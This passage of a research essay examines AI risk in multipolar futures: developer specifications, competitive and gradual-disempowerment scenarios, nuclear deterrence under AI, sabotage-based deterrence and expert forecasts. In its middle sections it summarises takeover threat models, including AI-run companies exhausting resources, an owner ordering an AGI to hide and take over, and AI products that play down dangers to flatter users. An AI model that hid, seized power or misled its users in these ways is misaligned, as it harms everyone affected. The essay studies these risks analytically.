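Developers can build AI that doesn't obey its user in everything. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company intends its models to behave, aims to prevent them "from causing serious harm to users or others." "Others" includes third parties who neither own the model nor pay for it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, outside developers and users conflict. Its competitor Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution*, which it treats as the "final authority" on its vision for them.

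Rules like these apply when someone asks an obedient AI to do harm. A model that reliably refuses to help design a pathogen can protect people whom the user doesn't care about. The rules do far less about neglect. The firm in the example declines to buy a safety measure but never asks its AI to hurt anybody, and a rule against causing harm doesn't give a model permission to spend its owner's money.

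In the example's last case, a stricter rule could keep the yearly risk of disaster at 0.1%. If the model refused to help expand any activity whose risk would reach 1% a year, the activity would stay at its original size. But someone would have to decide where to set that limit and how to estimate the risk, and the firm could switch to a developer with looser rules.

Models also don't always follow these rules, and the rules don't cover every model. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the models it was selling did not yet fully reflect its specification, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution's ideals. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A government with enough money can train its own model with whatever duties it chooses, if any.

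Developers also have interests of their own. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as an aim, alongside preventing harm to others. Self-protection could help prevent harm to others, since a company that expects to be sued for a disaster has more reason to test its safeguards. But third parties' protection would then depend partly on an incentive that limited liability weakens, as it does for the firm in the example.

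### Whether competition makes the neglect worse

Some researchers think competition among the governments and companies that control AI would make matters much worse, even if every AI did roughly what its owner asked.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story about companies that adopt software to help their managers. The software manages better than people do, and companies that use it less fall behind. The automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, forming what Critch calls a production web that needs no help from human-run businesses. They sell people cheap and plentiful goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they do any harm. In one version, governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have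 to relax their rules too or fall behind. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch argues that the order of events hardly matters. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers do, or banks might automate themselves before anyone replaces them, but the same pressure to produce would lead to the same result. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look at something, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind. Similarly, making one company's AI safer may do little unless the competitive pressure on all companies also falls.

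Higher liability damages would change a firm's decision only if victims could show that the firm had harmed them and the country imposing the damages could keep the firm from moving elsewhere. Critch does mention earlier work showing that competition sometimes improves safety standards, and that its effect varies between industries.

The production web doesn't fully work as an example of obedient AI, though, because an AI that served shareholders faithfully would not let its company use up the oxygen they breathe. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque sets of parameters tuned for productive business, which suggests that their AI systems were never fully aligned with anyone. In a milder version, the AI could be obedient throughout. A board could order its AI to stop consulting the board about safety because competitors' AI systems had stopped consulting theirs, and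 the resulting risk could fall on people who own no shares.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. In its scenario, as summarised in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI replaces human workers and then human economic decisions, fills culture with its own products, and runs an efficient bureaucracy in which democratic participation no longer works. Institutions slowly stop serving people, although no AI seizes power. Governments have looked after their populations partly because they needed people to work and pay taxes. If AI does the work, a government has less to lose from an epidemic, and so less reason to pay for vaccines.

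The early stages of that process could be an intermediate future, though the end isn't. Public spending on prevention might fall well before people lost control.

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that gradual disempowerment would leave everybody without power unless the AI systems were also misaligned. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most important states, and truthful AI could warn them of a coming catastrophe and help them agree to avoid it. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

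Davidson's reply is fairly persuasive that some people would stay in control, but it is much less reassuring about pandemics or war. He suggests that in the worst case leaders could wait in a bunker during fierce economic or military competition and take control of the resources afterwards. Those leaders would keep their power, but they would be even less exposed to the harm than the firm in the example, so a concentration of power could make neglect worse for everyone outside the bunker.

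Davidson also makes the strongest case he can for the other side, which weakens the hope that AI will make risks visible. In this scenario, AI could be excellent at finding risks, but most of its users would prefer not to know about them. They choose AI products that play down future dangers, developers compete to supply these products, and people dismiss warnings from more truthful systems as attacks on their way of life.

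*Why do we need social singularity?* doubts scenarios of a gradual loss of influence for a different reason, which is that they include only feedback that makes the danger grow. People who see their jobs or their safety at risk also form movements, strike and vote, and governments sometimes change course. The paper borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. This argument answers the claim that citizens would lose their influence without a fight. It is less reassuring about disasters that give no gradual warning, since people who have never lived through an engineered pandemic may not organise to prevent one. The paper also predicts that opposition to AI could lead to serious social conflict, which might weaken the institutions that prevention depends on.

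In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd (2024) worries more about attack than about slow decline. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because obedience seems easier to achieve than good values and because the people in charge of AI projects like power. He doubts that the first owners would stop everyone else from building AGI. To do so, they would probably have to sabotage rival projects and then monitor the whole world, which would take unusual nerve and could escalate to nuclear war. More and more people would therefore own an AGI capable of improving itself. Herd fears that one of them would eventually tell their AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over.

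The risk depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose each owner independently had a 1% chance per year of giving such an order. The chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 9% with nine owners and about 40% with fifty. One reader of Herd's post thought that more owners might make the world safer, because an aggressor would face a larger alliance. That would help only if the others could detect an attack and survive it.

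Herd describes the situation as a one-time prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Davidson thinks leaders would very probably face the dilemma repeatedly, which makes stable cooperation possible because each side can punish betrayal later. They disagree mainly about whether the first attack would be decisive. A decisive attack would leave no later round in which to punish it. Another reader doubted that attackers have such a large advantage in most fields, but said biotechnology comes closest. Herd's fear may therefore be justified for engineered pandemics, even if he is wrong about other kinds of attack.

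Two other readers proposed solutions. One argued that a sensibly designed AI would warn its owner if it could foresee that an order would lead to disaster, so every party would have superhuman advice in favour of cooperation. The other suggested ordering an obedient AI to do the right thing. Both proposals depend on the owner, who can ignore the advice and need never give that order. A third reader pointed out that building good values into the AI would not solve the problem either, since people can easily remove them from an open-source model without making it much less capable.

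After the discussion, Herd still thought none of the suggestions solved the problem. He concluded that humanity could probably live for a while with a handful of superintelligences controlled by different governments, but not indefinitely. He hopes the first leaders to discuss world politics with a superhuman AI will find the danger obvious, halt the spread of AGI and share its benefits widely enough that other governments agree to the halt. Each of those governments would still need some way to check that the others had stopped.

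## Nuclear deterrence among several states with advanced AI

The governments most likely to have rival superintelligences already have nuclear weapons. Whether one of them could use a lead in AI to dominate the others depends largely on whether nuclear weapons would still protect those that fell behind.

### Second strikes, counterforce and command

Deterring an opponent means persuading it not to act by making the action look too dangerous or too unlikely to succeed. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI would destroy this ability, and later explained their argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They say a first strike is suicidal as long as each side can retaliate devastatingly. An attacker could escape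 retaliation by destroying the whole enemy arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), by stopping launch orders from getting through, or by shooting down the surviving missiles.

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power expects to gain by striking first, even in a crisis, and none feels it must rush to build more weapons. It can break down even when nobody wants a war, because if two governments each fear that the other is about to destroy its missiles, both have a reason to fire early. Attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, are called counterforce.

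Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communication links that a government uses to watch for attacks and direct its nuclear weapons. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, divides the work into five functions: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The United States uses more than 150 separate systems for this work, from infrared satellites that detect the flare of a launch to mobile command centres.

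### Why three arsenals are harder to balance than two

Much of deterrence theory dates from the Cold War, when only the United States and the Soviet Union had very large arsenals. China is now building a third such arsenal. The Irregular Warfare Center describes a three-way competition in which each power is adding AI to its nuclear systems, none has agreed with the others on what human control means in practice, and few treaties remain to restrain them.

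Two nuclear states can each match the other's arsenal. When there is a third, a cautious government might want to match both rivals combined in case they joined forces, but the three states cannot all do this. If the arsenals are *x*, *y* and *z*, the first two governments want *x* ≥ *y* + *z* and *y* ≥ *x* + *z*. Adding these gives *z* ≤ 0, so the third state would have to disarm for both to get what they want.

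Second-strike deterrence doesn't require equality, but a third power makes it more expensive too. If a first strike would destroy a share *d* of a state's warheads and the state wants *R* survivors, it needs

*N* = *R* / (1 − *d*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a state needs 100 surviving warheads to deter one rival, whose attack would destroy 80% of its force. It must then have 500 warheads. With a second rival, it may want another 100 survivors so that retaliating against one doesn't leave it defenceless against the other, which would raise the total to 1,000. If the two rivals attacked together and destroyed 90% of the force, it would need 2,000. If AI raised that share to 95%, it would need 4,000. This arithmetic shows why a modest improvement in an attacker's ability to destroy warheads can set off a large build-up, and why hiding warheads better is often cheaper than building more.

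The other two governments might not believe that the 2,000 warheads were for retaliation. Preparations against one rival also threaten the other, since sensors that can follow Chinese submarines can probably follow Russian ones. And if a state finds an unknown intruder in its command network during a crisis, it has to work out which rival is responsible.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers rely mostly on low-frequency sound, which the sea distorts and background noise drowns out. Winter-Levy says submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

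AI could help detect submarines by combining signals that are too faint to be useful separately: sound, the slight disturbance that a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, and the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for wakes, and laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Both kinds of satellite would sometimes lose sight of a submarine, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

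AI might also speed up the research behind such sensors. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress at the old pace. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first deployed, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level it would have reached at the old pace by the end of that submarine's planned life. Superconductors make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors but need intense cooling, and Pruet and colleagues mention the possibility that AI could find materials that work at higher temperatures.

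This is meant as an illustration, not a forecast, and it covers only gains in knowledge. A navy would still have to build the sensors, keep them powered and place some of them in waters that its enemies patrol. Ten times as much research won't produce ten times the detection range if the signal fades into noise after a few kilometres. Still, submarines serve for decades, so a navy that waits for proof of a breakthrough may not have time to replace them.

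A state can help protect its missile submarines by jamming enemy sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and keeping the real ones close to home behind its own sensor networks. One proposal would put them in large lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. But navies don't always adapt in time. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy became good at following them, though it could not have found them all.

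### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. AI is well suited to finding these trucks, because the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. Pictures of the trucks from military parades could help train it.

An attacker can target a truck without knowing its exact position by bombarding the whole area where it might be. If the truck can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction, 30 minutes after the last sighting it could be anywhere within about 2,000 square kilometres. After ten minutes the area is only about 220 square kilometres, so faster analysis and faster missiles greatly reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs. The defender benefits from faster trucks, since doubling a truck's speed makes the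 area four times as large.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, which used to hide launchers. Decoy trucks and netting over roads remain cheap, and in a war the defender could shoot down satellites to open gaps in coverage. Few of these measures require advanced AI, but some are dangerous. Faster trucks have more accidents, and an attack on a satellite could be mistaken for the start of a nuclear strike.

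### Missile defence

A missile from Russia or China would travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound and reach the United States in less than 30 minutes. Defences might stop a single missile, but they would do much worse against hundreds, each perhaps accompanied by decoys that imitate a warhead's heat and radar signature. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

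AI could predict missile trajectories, tell warheads from decoys and help engineers design lighter interceptors. But it needs data from enemy missile tests to learn to distinguish warheads from decoys, and the enemy can stage misleading tests. Attackers can also use missiles that manoeuvre in flight, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and a desperate state could smuggle bombs into an enemy's cities.

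Missile defence becomes much more useful after a successful first strike. If a first strike destroys 90% of a state's 1,000 warheads and the attacker's defences stop 90% of the rest, ten get through. Together, the strike and the defences would stop 99% of the arsenal, even though neither would be close to perfect. Ten nuclear explosions in cities would still be among the worst disasters in history.

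### Cyberattacks on command systems

An attacker could try to prevent the order to use nuclear weapons, rather than find every weapon. AI might find software flaws that let an intruder blind early-warning sensors or block messages. Pruet and colleagues add that a breakthrough in codebreaking could let an attacker forge messages. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and the hardest to assess.

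Governments can isolate the most important equipment from outside networks and run several systems on different frequencies and software. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. An intruder who stays in a network long enough to be useful risks discovery, and the victim may take the intrusion for the first move of a nuclear attack. The attacker also has to test its software on a model of a network it only partly knows, because it can't rehearse on the real target.

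A successful attack on communications would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would need to destroy the weapons before communications came back. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country no longer exists. During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed Dead Hand, a system that would trigger retaliation if it detected signs that an attack had destroyed the leadership.

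### Cheap mass production

Many of these schemes are possible in principle but far too expensive. Pimpale argues that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. He measures the effect by the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one against the defence. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival's missile price stays the same, the ratio becomes ten to one in the defence's favour. The state with better AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

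Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. Nearly all of this is office work that AI might do. The remaining 31–51% goes to production. Even if AI made all the office work free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold fall would also require production to become roughly 70–80% cheaper. Pimpale argues that similar savings are possible in components. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. That makes large savings plausible, but a tenfold reduction by the mid-2030s looks optimistic because somebody must still assemble, fuel and launch the machines.

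The favourable ratio also depends on the interceptor becoming a hundred times cheaper, not ten, and on the rival's costs staying the same. If the interceptor became only ten times cheaper, it would cost $1 million, the same as the missile. If the missile also became ten times cheaper, the ratio would return to ten to one against the defence. Cheap decoys have a similar effect. If each missile releases ten decoys that the defence can't recognise, the defence needs eleven interceptors at $100,000 each, or $1.1 million, to stop a $1 million missile.

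In Pimpale's scenario, more accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which would produce little fallout. He estimates that a counterforce strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, so it might no longer seem unthinkable to a leader. But his estimate excludes deaths from retaliation, and a single submarine that escaped the strike could launch as many as 200 warheads in response.

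### Less time to decide

Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. If detecting a launch, checking the warning and sending an order take a total of 12 minutes, a leader has 18 minutes to decide how to respond to a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. A missile that takes 10 minutes would land before the order had been sent.

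AI could give leaders back some of that time. Agahi (2026) observes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI might improve how early-warning systems process, verify and present information. If checking a warning took four minutes less, a leader could use those minutes to decide how to respond. But generals might instead use the time to launch faster, and officers might come to trust the system's assessments too readily.

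Governments that fear for their command systems can also let junior commanders launch, or plan to launch on warning, before any warhead has landed. Both measures protect the ability to retaliate but make it easier for a false alarm to start a war. Governments could go further and automate the decision to launch. A *War on the Rocks* article suggests that this could make aggressive threats more believable, for example if Russia invaded a NATO country and threatened nuclear war should the alliance intervene. Such a threat normally sounds like a bluff because carrying it out would be suicidal, but a machine might carry it out anyway. The usual safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop", which the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls necessary but insufficient, since the nuclear powers have no agreed definition of it and no way to hold one another to it.

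### The case that arsenals will survive

The most general argument that AI won't end deterrence comes from the political scientist James Fearon in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. A disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to succeed together, and nobody can rehearse it, so he doesn't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the probability of success.

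If an enemy had ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, would have only about a 33% chance of destroying them all (0.99¹¹⁰). To raise that to 90%, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance against every target. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because a new sensor might find every submarine or, if it had an undetected flaw, miss them all. Success would therefore depend heavily on whether the attacker had understood its own technology.

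As Fearon describes it, Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) goes further, arguing from theoretical computer science that combining the sensor data needed for a splendid first strike is computationally intractable, and that a defender can make the problem arbitrarily harder with decoys and deception. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. A problem that is intractable in general can still have easy cases, such as when a navy has neglected its submarines. Geist's point about deception is stronger, because the defender can also use AI to deceive.

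If nuclear deterrence holds, a state with a large lead in AI might gain less than it hoped. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the side that cares more can outbid the other by accepting a higher risk of catastrophe. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, according to Winter-Levy, yet can't make it do much that it strongly opposes.

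Some American strategists think a first strike could be worthwhile even if it left the enemy with a few missiles. Under a policy called damage limitation, losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so a leader who thought war was coming anyway might choose a strike that would destroy 295 of 300 missiles. Most academic specialists reply that even a few warheads would do unacceptable damage. Engineering can't settle this disagreement, because how much damage is unacceptable is a political judgement.

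Fearon and Winter-Levy both allow that a temporary window of vulnerability opens if AI improves an attacker's abilities faster than its rivals adapt. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or a sea full of sensors in time to respond, but they might never notice that an intelligence agency had become much better at analysing the data it already had.

They might also imagine a window that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not it is true. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise treats beliefs about technical progress as an influence on the risks governments will take with AI in nuclear systems. Fearon's argument about whether a disarming strike would work is persuasive, but it may not persuade a frightened government.

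### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that expects a rival's AI to make its own arsenal useless could attack the AI project first. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this temptation, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes measures that escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

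A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages its rival's project before the dangerous system is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that it therefore doesn't matter much whether the victim can identify the saboteur.

Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Let *V* be the value of success to the racing state, *s* the probability that sabotage stops it, and *K* any further loss it suffers if sabotaged. Leaving aside the cost of the project, racing is worthwhile if

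(1 − *s*)*V* > *sK*

If *K* is zero, the state does better by racing unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 80% of the time, stopping is better only if *K* exceeds a quarter of *V*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing is made less attractive by two things: the state would have to spend heavily on protection, and it would reveal its hostile intentions, which would justify stronger measures against it. They add that MAIM would still be useful if it only slowed the race or pushed it towards safer methods.

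Rivals also need to be able to see the AI progress they are supposed to stop. Jason Ross Arnold raises this problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* stresses that there must be some level of progress that others can detect and interrupt in time. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest "intelligence recursion" as that level, meaning AI research done by AI systems without human involvement. David Abecassis objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months or years, and that a vague threat can deter too, as American warnings about attacks on the power grid seem to. But a vague threat can also lead a nervous government to attack a harmless project.

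Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. Its defenders argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any such race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but they also advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that if projects became immune to hacking and covert sabotage, only missile strikes could stop them, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Yet a data centre that a foreign government can penetrate may also be open to criminals who want to steal the model.

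Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM would work if the United States led and China threatened sabotage. The estimate multiplies three probabilities: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave China nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. The remaining 75% includes futures in which China never feels threatened enough to act and others in which sabotage leads to war.

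Pruet and colleagues show that the danger depends on the pace of AI progress. If its military benefits arrive gradually, the weaker side has time to respond and little reason to attack, but if they arrive abruptly, it may prefer to go to war before it becomes helpless. Even if the United States and China agreed on rules, a third power such as Russia could still feel threatened by both. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that states with weak AI programmes might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' models.

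MAIM and nuclear deterrence also partly substitute for each other. The more confident China is that its submarines will survive, the less it needs to bomb a data centre. Measures that make arsenals harder to destroy could therefore prevent a war over AI.

### How people could lose control of deterrence

One state might become able to disarm all the others, which would end deterrence. To do so, it would probably have to keep its lead in AI for years, because satellites, interceptors and underwater drones take time to build. Its rivals would also have to fail at copying the technology, hiding their weapons and finding other ways to deliver them. Wildeford and Delaney, whose criticisms Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Intelligence recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could widen that gap quickly, but the leading state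 would still need factories and a president willing to risk the country on an untested plan.

Deterrence could also survive while people lost control of it. This requires much less, because governments need only fear a disarming strike. Delegating launch authority, automating retaliation and trusting a faster warning system could each look like a sensible precaution, but together they could leave nobody with time to stop a mistaken launch. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems with AI in mind, because AI is entering them before the safeguards are in place.

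A state with well-hidden weapons and sturdy communications can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, so investing in both helps keep the decision to launch with people. But even in a multipolar future where deterrence holds, several governments can still destroy each other's cities, and there is a risk of nuclear war every year that future lasts.

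## How likely forecasters think the in-between futures are

Whether rival governments will still aim missiles at each other in 2050 depends partly on how AI develops by then. Nobody can calculate how likely each outcome is, but several groups have asked experts and experienced forecasters for probabilities. These groups rarely ask about intermediate futures directly, so most of the evidence comes from answers about AI's impact, catastrophes and disease.

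### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most detailed answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The institute runs and studies forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, made up of 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. In the first three surveys, the four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, though individual experts disagreed widely.

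LEAP forecasters often answer the same question for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. Both scenarios describe what AI can do, regardless of how much people use it.

### Impact by 2040

For Wave 8, in April and May 2026, panellists divided 100% among the levels of a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The table gives the average answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first row is 100% minus the sum of the other rows.

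| AI's impact by 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or lower | Credit cards, or something less important | 30% | 34.5% |
| Level 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

LEAP has also given the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9, so levels 9 and 10 together roughly match transformative AI. Experts therefore put about 35% on transformative AI by 2040 and 65% on something smaller. The scale doesn't separate good effects from bad ones, and people could remain in charge at level 9. But an AI that killed everyone or solved all of humanity's major problems would surely belong at level 10, to which experts give only 11%.

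These expectations have risen since the panel first answered the question in mid-2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most respondents (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level.

Wave 8 also asked about AGI, using a definition that is easier to test than RAND's. The system must be on sale, outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much as those professionals. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances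 by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Since this kind of AGI is still well short of superintelligence, the median expert apparently expects decades in which people still have to deal with nuclear war and pandemics themselves.

### Catastrophes from AI and from other causes

In Wave 9 (May and June 2026), LEAP asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which would now mean over 800 million deaths. Neither the Second World War nor the 1918 influenza killed that large a share, and climate change could kill over 800 million people in fifty years without meeting the definition.

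In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the probability of AI causing a catastrophe of this size at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the increase mainly to governments and societies having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow so large, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

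Panellists also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median for 2100 was 15%, so subtracting AI's 10% leaves about 5 percentage points for everything else. Under slow progress, the total has to be calculated from AI's share of it, which the median expert put at roughly 30%. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is about 6.7%.

| Catastrophe by 2100 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
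|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the total | about 30% | 67% |
| From any cause | about 6.7% (inferred) | 15% |
| Left for other causes | about 4.7 points | 5 points |

The last row is almost the same under rapid progress, but it should be much smaller if experts believed that advanced AI would solve humanity's other major problems. In the earlier argument about whether to build superintelligence first, *f* stood for the share of other risks that superintelligence would remove. These medians suggest that *f* is close to zero for rapid progress by 2030, and if *f* is zero, that argument gives almost no reason to build AI sooner.

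The subtraction is rough, though, because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians. Suppose three forecasters gave these answers:

- Anna: 1% from AI, 15% from any cause
- Ben: 10% from AI, 11% from any cause
- Chloe: 20% from AI, 40% from any cause

The median for AI is 10% and the median for any cause is 15%, as in LEAP, a difference of 5 points. But the three people leave 14, 1 and 20 points for other causes, so the median remainder is 14 points. With different answers, it could just as easily be 1. The 67% is somewhat reassuring because the institute calculated it from each respondent's own two answers and it matches 10 divided by 15, but there is no similar check on the slow-progress total.

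Subtraction also leaves out centuries with both an AI catastrophe and one that AI didn't cause, such as a nuclear war. If the two were independent, a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance of at least one of the two would imply a 5.6% chance of the other (1 − 0.85/0.90), rather than the 5% that subtraction gives. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the medians.

The definition of an AI catastrophe matters more. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to make a virus, or a faulty warning system started a nuclear war, many panellists would presumably include the deaths in AI's 10%. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share thought the other routes were substantial dangers even without AI. Since AI's 10% probably includes some pandemics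 and nuclear wars that AI helped to cause, the conventional catastrophic risk under rapid progress is probably more than 5 points.

The two remainders could also be nearly equal because the scenarios differ only in what AI can do by 2030. A world with slow progress until then could still build superintelligence in 2045, and by 2100 the two worlds might look much alike. The medians therefore show that experts don't expect an early arrival of powerful AI to remove the other risks, but they are weaker evidence about what superintelligence would do if it lasted for most of a century.

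The 5 points are also an average over very different futures. Suppose half of the futures with rapid progress are intermediate, and all catastrophes from other causes happen in those. The risk within an intermediate future would then be 10%. Someone who thought only a quarter of the futures were intermediate would have to put that risk at 20%, or conclude that 5 points is too high.

### Diseases that powerful AI would leave behind

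Forecasts for ordinary diseases are more favourable to AI. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. In Wave 10, in June and July 2026, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 under slow AI progress and 500,000, about 70% fewer, under rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

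Half a million deaths is still a lot for a world where AI matched the best humans twenty years earlier. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered drugs would make much difference in the near term, because deaths stay high where people are poor and health systems are inadequate. Several replied that AI might reduce the poverty itself. Their disagreement is about health systems and incomes, and only indirectly about how capable the AI is.

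The other forecasts in Wave 10 describe a similar world. Under rapid progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, against about 2% recently, while growth in developing economies stays close to 6%. The forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 95 instead of 85. These would be enormous gains, but this is still an intermediate future, with rich and poor countries and people dying of treatable infections. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance to even faster growth in advanced economies, of at least 10% a year in 2050.

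### Metaculus on the Five Worlds

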